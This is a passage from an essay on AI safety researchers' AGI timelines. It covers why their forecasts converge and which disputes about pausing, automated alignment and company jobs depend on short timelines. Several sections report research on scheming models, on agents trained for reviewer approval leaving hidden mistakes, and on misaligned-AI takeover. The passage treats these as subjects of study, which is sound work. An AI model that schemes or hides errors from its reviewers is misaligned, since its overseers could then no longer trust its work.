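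MacAskill's recollection supports Garfinkel's. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he referred to the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that AGI would arrive within five years. The success of DeepMind's Go programs had already frightened people. MacAskill thinks the researchers were remarkably right about the importance of scaling up AI systems but obviously wrong about the date. A couple of people with a good argument seem to have alarmed the community, and some of the later retreat from short timelines may just have been the alarm wearing off.

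### Who joins the field

AI safety researchers can agree on short timelines without adopting the belief from one another, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to join the field. Suppose 1,000 graduates hear about AI safety, 300 with short timelines and 700 with long ones. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second take jobs in the field, it gains 30 people with short timelines and 7 with long ones. The share with short timelines is 30% among the graduates and 81% among the recruits.

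The field's name adds to the effect. The AI ethicists titotal mentioned do related work under another label, so a survey of "AI safety" misses them and the remaining group looks more united.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a rough measure of how safety researchers' views differ from those of others in machine learning. In its survey, 111 people with a background in machine learning rated their agreement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also more inclined than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 against 2.40.

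These figures fit the selection explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. All nine averages Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they are based on only seven people's answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have influenced one another. The statement also combines a date with an attitude, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks it is worth worrying about now could disagree as strongly as someone who expects it in 2030.

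A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first, the belief or the job. It is easy to get the order wrong, as happened in the discussion of Garfinkel's memories. Garfinkel's colleague had suggested that newer safety researchers disagreed with MIRI because they came from machine learning. Rohin Shah, one of those researchers, replied that neither he nor the others named had that background, and that they had taken up machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI.

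### Telling the explanations apart

Safety researchers could come to agree on a 2033 timeline through selection, copying or a shared response to evidence. The agreement would develop differently in each case.

| What to look at | If selection explains it | If copying explains it | If common evidence explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' dates | Early before they join | Move towards colleagues' dates after they join | Similar to those of outsiders who know the same facts |
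| Dates given before and after discussion | About equally spread out | Closer together afterwards | About equally spread out, unless people share new facts |
| When people revise | No particular pattern | Soon after influential people revise | After events, both inside and outside the field |

In 2017, Ord asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's, although they had presumably discussed the subject before. The medians, which he reported in a reply to Yudkowsky, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035, so some agreement on the mid-2030s predates the publicity since ChatGPT.

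The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had almost the same median, 2033, but none of the 59 gave a date after 2045. A larger group would normally give a wider range. The late dates may have disappeared because nine years of progress made them implausible, because people who hold them don't get invited to such meetings, or because those people have adopted their colleagues' view. The definitions and the people also differed, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

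According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, short timelines spread quickly through the AI world early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then lengthened again in the second half. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why its author's timelines lengthened. The year had not brought the unusually fast progress the author had thought possible, and full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to require a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend.

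In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why so many experts' timelines had grown longer. By the time he published it, opinion was well into shifting again. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later and then earlier, and Kokotajlo and colleagues began their April update by reminding readers that they had promised to update in both directions.

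Safety researchers have moved their timelines both earlier and later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only talk each other into earlier dates. They could still be copying a few attentive forecasters, whose revisions they would follow in either direction. Better evidence that timelines respond to events comes from people with no reason to follow safety researchers. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that opinion two months later. Machine learning researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier around the time of ChatGPT's release, and superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. Events therefore probably explain much of the *change* in safety researchers' timelines.

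Benchmark results don't explain why safety researchers' dates are so much earlier than other people's. LEAP's experts had access to the same results as the safety leaders, but their median date was more than twenty years later. Selection seems the most likely reason for much of that gap, since it requires only that people prefer to work on problems they think are coming. Copying may better explain why safety researchers' dates are so close together, given how uncertain individual forecasters are.

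Some people already try to avoid starting a cascade. A commenter on Forethought's essay gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and said they usually state something close to their own judgment for this reason. Taking other people's views into account would make their median somewhat later. If many researchers leave out this adjustment, their published dates will be more independent but also slightly earlier than what they believe on reflection. The commenter added that their own judgment is hard to separate from other people's views, since it came from talking to a wide range of people.

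A training programme could investigate this fairly easily by asking applicants for their AI timelines before they arrive and again a year later, including applicants who ended up working elsewhere. If both groups gave early dates both times, selection would be the main explanation. If only those who joined moved towards their colleagues' dates, the evidence would be an unlikely explanation, since both groups could see it.

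## Which disputes within AI safety depend on short timelines

Safety researchers could agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still spend most of their time arguing about unrelated questions. In 2019 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined a team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind the funder's work on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that one summary of the hypotheses they were investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Some of these hypotheses could be true and others false. For example, AI might arrive in 2060 and then improve itself explosively, or it might arrive next year and prove easy to control.

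The substitution test changes only the assumption that AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, will arrive soon. Suppose both sides of a dispute came to believe that the median date for AGI is 2060, with no more than a few percent chance of it before 2036. Of six disputes among safety researchers, one would mostly disappear, three would take a different form, and two would stay largely the same.

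### Whether to pause

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He does want to slow development, and his proposals include having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

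Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he thought American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

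Amodei and Lifland both assume that dangerous AI is close. Amodei's first reason for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Lifland counts delays in weeks and months. His group estimates from its modelling that the 60–90 day wait would delay expert-level AI by about three and a half to five months. The group gives roughly even odds of expert-level AI before 2028, so by that forecast the wait would add between a quarter and two-fifths to the time left before it arrives. If expert-level AI were due in 2060, five extra months would add only about 1%, which hardly seems enough to justify a law.

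A pause would also lose its urgency if timelines were long. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during its development. If the median forecast for AGI were 2060, the companies could improve their security without pausing. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between the two, and convinced each other on many points. If AGI were decades away, that question would matter much less, since slowing down could wait.

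The argument over whether one company should pause alone depends even more on short timelines. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, criticised a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it as the view that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and warn the media and governments. Alexander wants to keep open another option, which he calls plan C. The more careful companies would race ahead, build very powerful AI with as long a lead as they could get, and use that lead to make it safe before a less careful company caught up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring two options to plan C: a pause that everyone agrees to or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded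 companies.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't stop too.

Plan C and Irving's pause are both plans for companies near the end of a race. A six-month lead is worth a lot if the race ends in 2027 but almost nothing if it ends in 2060, because the companies that have it may no longer exist by then. If the race ends that late, a company would lose little by pausing today and gain little by racing.

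*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) sides with Alexander, arguing in part that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. Decker means this to be reassuring, which suggests that the participants in this debate are thinking in terms of years rather than decades. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence the views in it.

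Buterin sorts opinion about the near future into two schools. The first expects AI to be only as big as the industrial revolution or the internet for now, and asks who will get a share of it. The second thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and is horrified that people who believe this are still building it. Disputes between the schools are about timelines, so a short timeline can't be their shared premise. But Lifland, Amodei and Christiano all expect very powerful AI soon, and their disagreement about pausing is almost entirely within the second school.

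Lifland and Amodei would still disagree on a few points if timelines were longer. Lifland thinks nobody should build existentially dangerous AI until they know with high confidence how to do it safely, and Amodei seems to accept a lower standard. With longer timelines, they could disagree about this for decades without it affecting what any company did in 2027.

People would also still disagree about whether a temporary stop would become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand, since people are unlikely to forget about such a good technology. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that investment drives most of today's progress and investors are easily spooked, so a pause would probably mean an AI winter. But wolajacy's argument relies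 on a short timeline. The present boom can be the best chance to build superintelligence only if it lasts until superintelligence is built, and no investment boom seems likely to last until 2060.

### Disputes that change shape

Safety researchers disagree about how much to rely on AI to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Supporters of relying on AI hope that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving one another. In memos for the February 2026 summit, some safety leaders treated this as a viable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

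Some evidence suggests that AI can do part of the job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and kept trying to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the best of the agents. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

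Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about a different kind of task in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a more capable model in real-world use. If developers train agents to win the approval of human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments would expose such mistakes in most sciences, but the first sign of one in alignment could be a dangerous AI that is already in use.

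Bowkis and colleagues also think people could combine the evidence wrongly even if every study were sound. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Suppose we start at even odds, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they might provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be 3 to 1, leaving a 25% chance that the model is scheming.

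The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix has worked, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly distinguishes running experiments, which suits the abilities AI is now acquiring, from conceptual work such as deciding what to measure.

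The reasoning in Bowkis and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on a date, so it would be just as strong if AGI were coming in 2060. But the case for automating alignment research despite the risk would be weaker. If superintelligence may arrive within two years, human researchers probably can't solve alignment first, and automated research may be the only plan. With thirty-four years, people could do most of the conceptual work themselves and delegate only what they knew how to check. The two sides would still disagree about how much to delegate, but neither could appeal to an emergency.

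The argument about working inside the leading companies would change in a similar way. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, addresses researchers who trained with him or on his work. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He adds that outside groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, are short of time and people. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who left to join METR, thinks we may be living with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years and expects competition to push every company to underinvest in safety.

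Carlsmith had made the opposite move ten months earlier, joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. To explain how a company like Anthropic is supposed to improve the rest of the industry, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

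If the median forecast were 2060, nobody would need to decide where to be for the final two years. A researcher could spend a decade at an AI company, learn how it works, and still have twenty years left to campaign against it. People would still argue about whether to reform institutions from inside or outside, as they do about oil companies and armies. A moral objection would also remain. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that you need a very good reason to keep helping build something that might kill everyone. This principle applies at any date, but it is harder to apply to someone who works on a chatbot if the dangerous systems are decades away.

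Bengio changed his priorities when his timelines shortened. He used to tell himself that catastrophic risks from AI, if they were real, were remote and that other people would find solutions in time, and he carried on with his research. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. His case doesn't isolate the effect of timelines, because he now attributes his earlier belief to motivated reasoning, and the distant date may have been as much an excuse for continuing his research as a reason.

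Safety researchers also disagree about whether to worry first about AI that escapes human control or about people who use obedient AI to seize power. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of MIRI, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, in which case it hardly matters who builds it. Buterin worries more about who builds it. He thinks plan C, despite its careful tone, amounts to the same thing as openly jingoistic plans for American dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys race to get powerful AI before the bad guys. Herd and cousin_it had earlier debated how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few.

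Both dangers would be just as bad in 2060, and people could still disagree about which was more likely, but the practical advice would change. Today's fears about a seizure of power concern particular companies and governments, and nobody knows who will run them in 2060. Stronger legal limits on what leaders can do with AI might last that long, but work on the quirks of current models would probably be out of date unless the AI of 2060 closely resembled today's.

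### Disputes that stand

The disagreement about how difficult alignment is hardly depends on timelines. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, while Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is somewhere in between. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models pretty well aligned, and he thinks it would be a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want. But he is very worried about future models.

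Bensinger and colleagues disagree with Amodei about what training does to a system's goals. The answer should be the same in 2060 as in 2028 if developers use the same methods. Bensinger and colleagues have short timelines, and would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but none of the five key points in their argument includes a date.

Developers might not use the same methods, however. Bensinger and colleagues predict extinction if our understanding stays roughly as it is, so a later date should make them less pessimistic about the outcome without changing their view of the problem. A later date would also make current evidence less relevant. Claude's good behaviour and its lapses are evidence about superintelligence if superintelligence will be one of Claude's near descendants, but much weaker evidence if it will come from a technique that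 nobody has invented yet.

The dispute over whether progress would jump once AI can improve AI also does not depend on short timelines. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), two of its researchers, James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discuss whether AI could rapidly make itself smarter by improving its own algorithms, without new chips. One reason for doubt is that some of the biggest breakthroughs, such as the transformer design behind today's chatbots, show their advantage only at large scale. Automated researchers that can run only small experiments might therefore miss the next one. Progress might also stall for lack of data, or produce AI that excels in the laboratory but not in the real world, though Davidson thinks neither problem would stop progress.

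Alignment itself might also slow AI development, because an AI that worried about its successor having different goals might refuse to build one. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) loves this argument but disagrees with it, partly because machines might have broader values than people do, making it easier for them to build a successor they could accept.

A simple model shows why the starting date doesn't matter much here. Suppose that AI takes over AI research and doubles its own ability in the first 12 months, and that each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

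12 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*⁹) months.

If *k* is 0.8, because smarter AI finds improvements faster than they become harder to find, the process takes about four and a half years, with more than half of the doublings in the last two years. If *k* is 1.2, it takes 26 years. People who disagree about a sudden jump are disagreeing about *k*, and the formula does not include the year in which the process begins. The starting year could still matter indirectly, since by 2060 there would probably be far more computing power for experiments, which might lower *k*.

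### The same disputes before short timelines

People were already having some of these disputes when most experts thought advanced AI was a long way off, so we can use history as well as thought experiments to judge which disputes depend on short timelines. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI would take off suddenly. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself until it left everyone else far behind. Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, with many competitors learning from one another. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, a year before AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom. According to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), Jane Street scheduled a new debate on the question for October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt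 and Jaime Sevilla.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. It defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the later AI Impacts surveys used. The median date among the 170 respondents was 2040, so a typical respondent had a long timeline even if anything up to twenty years counts as short.

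| Group | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The most cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

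Attendees of the philosophy conference and the Greek researchers gave dates only two years apart, but the first group's estimated probability of catastrophe was three times the second's, so timelines can't explain much of that difference. AGI conference attendees gave the earliest dates, the fastest progress afterwards and the highest risk, so these beliefs may be related. But Müller and Bostrom describe that group as committed to making general AI the goal of AI research, and such people could easily differ from others on all three questions without one belief influencing the others.

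Computer scientists disagreed about the risk as early as 1973. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported that year. The most common estimate was that computers would take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence. When asked about an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

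The dispute about pausing has no comparable history. The first prominent call for AI companies to pause came in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the result of the substitution test but is weak evidence, because in 2012 there were no giant training runs to pause. We also can't infer from the older debates how much attention takeoff or alignment would get today if AGI still seemed thirty years off, because far fewer people took part in them.

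### What the February survey adds

The safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey disagreed about timelines, so we can check whether their priorities differed too. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The danger of people using AI to take over averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, which the organisers found perhaps the most surprising result.

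Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI. Those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer, and were almost entirely responsible for the negative overall average.

Insiders also disagree about timelines, and those with different timelines have different priorities, even though many people on opposite sides of the 2032 line were only a few years apart. If a gap this small goes with different priorities, moving timelines to 2060 would presumably change priorities much more.

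The survey doesn't show that people's priorities depend on when they expect AGI. People who are more afraid of misaligned AI might both expect it sooner and want to spend more on it. But the respondents' risk estimates correlated only weakly with their dates (*r* = −0.25). If we treat the 59 respondents as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no correlation at all. Fear of misaligned AI therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that people who expect AGI by 2030 think alignment must be solved now if it is to be solved at all, while people who expect it in 2037 think others will have time to work on it and look for a more neglected problem.

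Kulveit pointed out that the question was confusing. Some respondents may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something. If respondents who gave later dates were more likely to assume a fixed budget, that would explain part of the difference, though there is no obvious reason to expect this.

### Questions that nobody argues about

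A critic could accept all of this and reply that short timelines determine which disputes arise. If everyone in a field expects AGI within ten years, nobody will bother to argue about a research programme that needs thirty. The substitution test examines only existing disputes, so it can't detect disputes that short timelines prevented.

The critic is right about the test, but another way to look for missing questions is to ask what funders turn down and why. Only one researcher has reported this, but some funders apparently dismissed work on enhancing human intelligence because timelines were short, so a belief about dates removed a topic from the agenda. If their median estimate for AGI had been 2060, children born today could be in the middle of their research careers when it arrived, and the funders would have needed a different reason to refuse.

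Another way is to compare today's questions with those of an earlier period. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and 40% chose artificial neural networks. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 29% overall, but by 46% at the AGI conferences and none of the most cited researchers. Anyone who wanted to make AI safe in 2012 had to consider several very different kinds of machine. The 2026 disputes about pausing, automated research and company jobs are nearly all about systems descended from today's language models. Much of this narrowing happened because neural networks turned out to work extremely well, but someone who expected AGI in 2060 would still have good reason to ask about the alternatives.

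Surveys can also narrow what researchers study. CaML, the group behind the July 2026 polls on alignment controversies, hopes the answers will help ground its research agenda. Most of the questions cover only the next two years, so a disagreement about the 2040s would not show up in the results or in any research CaML based on them.

Some AI safety debates still concern the very long future. Grace and wolajacy, for example, disagree about whether humanity would ever restart AI development after stopping it. The memos for the February summit also showed broad agreement that being ready for several possible futures is more important than predicting which one will arrive. Still, the funders' replies suggest that short timelines influence which questions safety researchers ask, even where timelines don't affect the answers. If AGI arrives in 2030, little will have been lost by not starting a twenty-year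 research programme in 2026, but if it arrives in 2060, the programme could have finished fourteen years earlier.

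## The case for planning around short timelines without expecting them

A funder can turn down a thirty-year research programme without expecting AGI to arrive first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, called the early arrival of AI relatively unlikely but argued that people might still be preparing for it too little, because if it did come early they would have no time to prepare later. Researchers who reason this way will work as though AI were close, whatever their median. The argument goes roughly as follows:

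1. AI has a fair chance of arriving early.
2. Work done now does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late.
3. If AI arrives late, people can do the remaining work later.
4. So most of today's effort should go to the early case.

None of these steps requires an early median.

### How likely is likely enough?

Most people in these debates accept that transformative AI has a fair chance of arriving early. Ord, whose median estimate is 2038, gives about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Ord's essay on broad timelines, gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

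The harder question is what we lose by preparing for early AI if it doesn't come early. In one forum debate, a user said that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the effort going into AI safety. Another replied that this depends on how likely other catastrophes are, since the same money could have gone to nuclear disarmament. A third pointed out that a successful campaign to pause AI might do harm if the systems it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical researchers.

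Comparing expected benefits can answer the point about disarmament. The point about pausing is harder to answer, because if the premise of a pause campaign is false, the campaign does more harm the more it succeeds. A reader of Greenblatt's reply had a similar worry about racing and suspected that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward. Neither worry applies much to ordinary alignment research, which is mostly wasted if premature.

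### Does work count for more if time is short?

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two reasons to plan around short timelines without expecting them. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on AI safety, so each of them contributes more. People can also predict AI development over the next few years more easily than over the next twenty, so plans for early arrival are more likely to fit. Greenblatt adds that early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to reduce, and that people think more concretely about a world like the present one.

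As early as 2020, Kokotajlo asked whether neglect was a reason to favour plans for short timelines. One consideration raised under the question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* was that some safety researchers already worked on the projects most likely to build transformative AI soon. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it.

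The fullest reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that compares three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" for the impact a strategy would have in a given case, leaving aside how likely the case is. For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover,

impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

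People who favour the early case usually think only about the reduction in risk. But avoiding a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for some other reason. The note's two authors each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the earlier items in the list have gone well. One author's estimates were:

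| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **Product** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.16** |

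The main problem in the 2027 case is that a handful of people might seize power during a very rapid transition. In the 2045 case, it is that China is more likely to lead, which the authors expect to give authoritarian government more influence over the future.

On this author's figures, the future is worth about 30% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. On the other author's figures, it is worth 54% more. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

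These numbers are rough. The published product for 2045 is 0.14, although the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. More importantly, according to the paper, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the early case look best. The intended lesson is that the calculation should include the value of the future, which seems right whatever the exact numbers are.

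Even at face value, a factor of 1.5 is not very large. An experienced researcher might well reduce risk by several times as much in the early case, when few other people have had time to work on the problem. Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field and can start at once should aim at that case. It thinks funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is little time to start projects or train researchers.

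They tentatively favour 2045 for work that would improve the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better. They think people are more likely to keep control of AI with longer to prepare, and this work pays off only if people keep control. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this counterargument, but doubts both that such work has more leverage when timelines are long and that it should take up a large share of the field's effort.

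### Can the rest wait?

The case for leaving some work until later is strongest if there will be many more people to do it. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be between 2.1 and 6 times as large after eight more years, and between 5.6 and 56 times as large after eighteen. But the community might also shrink. Ord fears that if years pass without the transformation safety researchers warned about, their ideas will seem discredited and they will have less influence when it does arrive.

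Some work has to start early because it is slow. A student who starts a PhD in 2035 won't be a senior researcher by 2037, however much money is available by then. Ord's list of slow work includes foundational research, PhDs, new research fields, new organisations and careers in government. Forethought adds outreach to school and university students, support for politicians running for junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China.

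Toner recounts that people who worried about advanced AI before ChatGPT made the same point. They thought research, international agreement and better security at the leading companies could take decades, so there was reason to begin at once even if advanced AI was twenty years away.

Ord estimates how much value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive before the project has an effect. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to write and publish it. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Greenblatt's odds for the automation of AI research, it would keep about half. Even then, a slow project three times as valuable as the best quick one would be the better choice, unless quick work had much more leverage. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to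 have much effect should stick with it about half the time.

The better argument for leaning towards the early case may be that work aimed at it often helps in the late case too. Greenblatt expects this work to transfer fairly well, and better than work aimed at the late case would transfer to the early one. Forethought agrees that researchers who prepare for early AI could move on to other problems if it doesn't come. But not all of their work will remain useful. A detailed plan for influencing today's leading companies might be useless in 2035 if other companies are leading by then.

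### Does the date change the work?

This argument assumes that short and long timelines call for different work. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a 2022 essay by someone with about a decade in AI policy, including four years at OpenAI, argues that they mostly don't. It says that whether AGI is near or fairly distant, people should improve risk assessment, get companies to coordinate on safety, start serious regulation, and bring competent people into companies and governments. The essay accepts that plans for one year and for a hundred years would differ, but its author had seen few cases in which a more confident forecast would have helped much.

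The main example comes from OpenAI, where the author and some colleagues were confident between 2020 and 2022 that AI would get much better at producing language and images. Knowing this didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to study the risks of each system once it existed and win over people who had ignored the forecasts.

The essay is persuasive about the items on its list, most of which would be as sensible under a 2045 timeline as under a 2027 one. It is less persuasive about how much of each to do. A government should probably regulate AI in either case, but a funder with one grant to give must still choose between a two-year engineering project and a fellowship for undergraduates. The essay invited realistic examples of timelines changing policy, and the dispute over pausing now looks like a good one.

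### How lopsided should the split be?

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI comes early and a 40% chance that it comes late. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. Suppose also that the value of work in each case grows with the logarithm of the effort put into it, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If *p* is the probability of a case and *L* is the leverage of work aimed at it, the best share of effort for the early case is

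*p*(early) × *L*(early) / [*p*(early) × *L*(early) + *p*(late) × *L*(late)].

If early and late work have equal leverage, the best split is 60 to 40. A 95 to 5 split is best only if probability times leverage is 19 times as high for early work as for late work. The probabilities have a ratio of 1.5, so early work would need about 12.7 times the leverage of late work (19 / 1.5).

If leverage is actually equal, choosing a 95 to 5 split would do as much damage as keeping the 60 to 40 split and wasting 43% of all the effort.

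The answer depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly and it pays to concentrate more:

| Leverage of early work compared with late work | Best early share (logarithm) | Best early share (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as much | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | 60% | 69% |
| Twice as much | 75% | 90% |
| 5 times as much | 88% | 98% |
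| 12.7 times as much | 95% | Over 99% |

If returns grow with the square root of effort, 2.9 times the leverage is enough to justify a 95 to 5 split, but nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in AI safety.

The formula also leaves out the work that people will do in the future if AI comes late. Let *F* be the amount of future effort that could do the same jobs, as a multiple of today's effort. With logarithmic value and equal leverage, the best early share becomes 0.6 × (1 + *F*), up to a maximum of 100%. It reaches 95% when *F* is only 0.58, so a lopsided split can be best without a large difference in leverage if future workers can easily do what today's workers leave undone. If the community keeps growing, *F* will be far above 0.58 for work that can wait, and all of today's effort on it should go to the early case. For work that nobody can start later, *F* is zero and the best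 split is 60 to 40 again.

The case for planning around short timelines depends largely on how much work can wait. It supports postponing experiments that a larger field could run in 2035, but it is a poor reason to stop training the people who would run them.

Even under Kokotajlo's forecasts, some slow work is worthwhile. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next one and 37% after that. If effort had equal leverage in each period and its value grew logarithmically, more than a third of it would go to preparing for AI that arrives after January 2033. Kokotajlo has since moved the dates earlier, so that share would now be smaller.

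### A plan that moves the date

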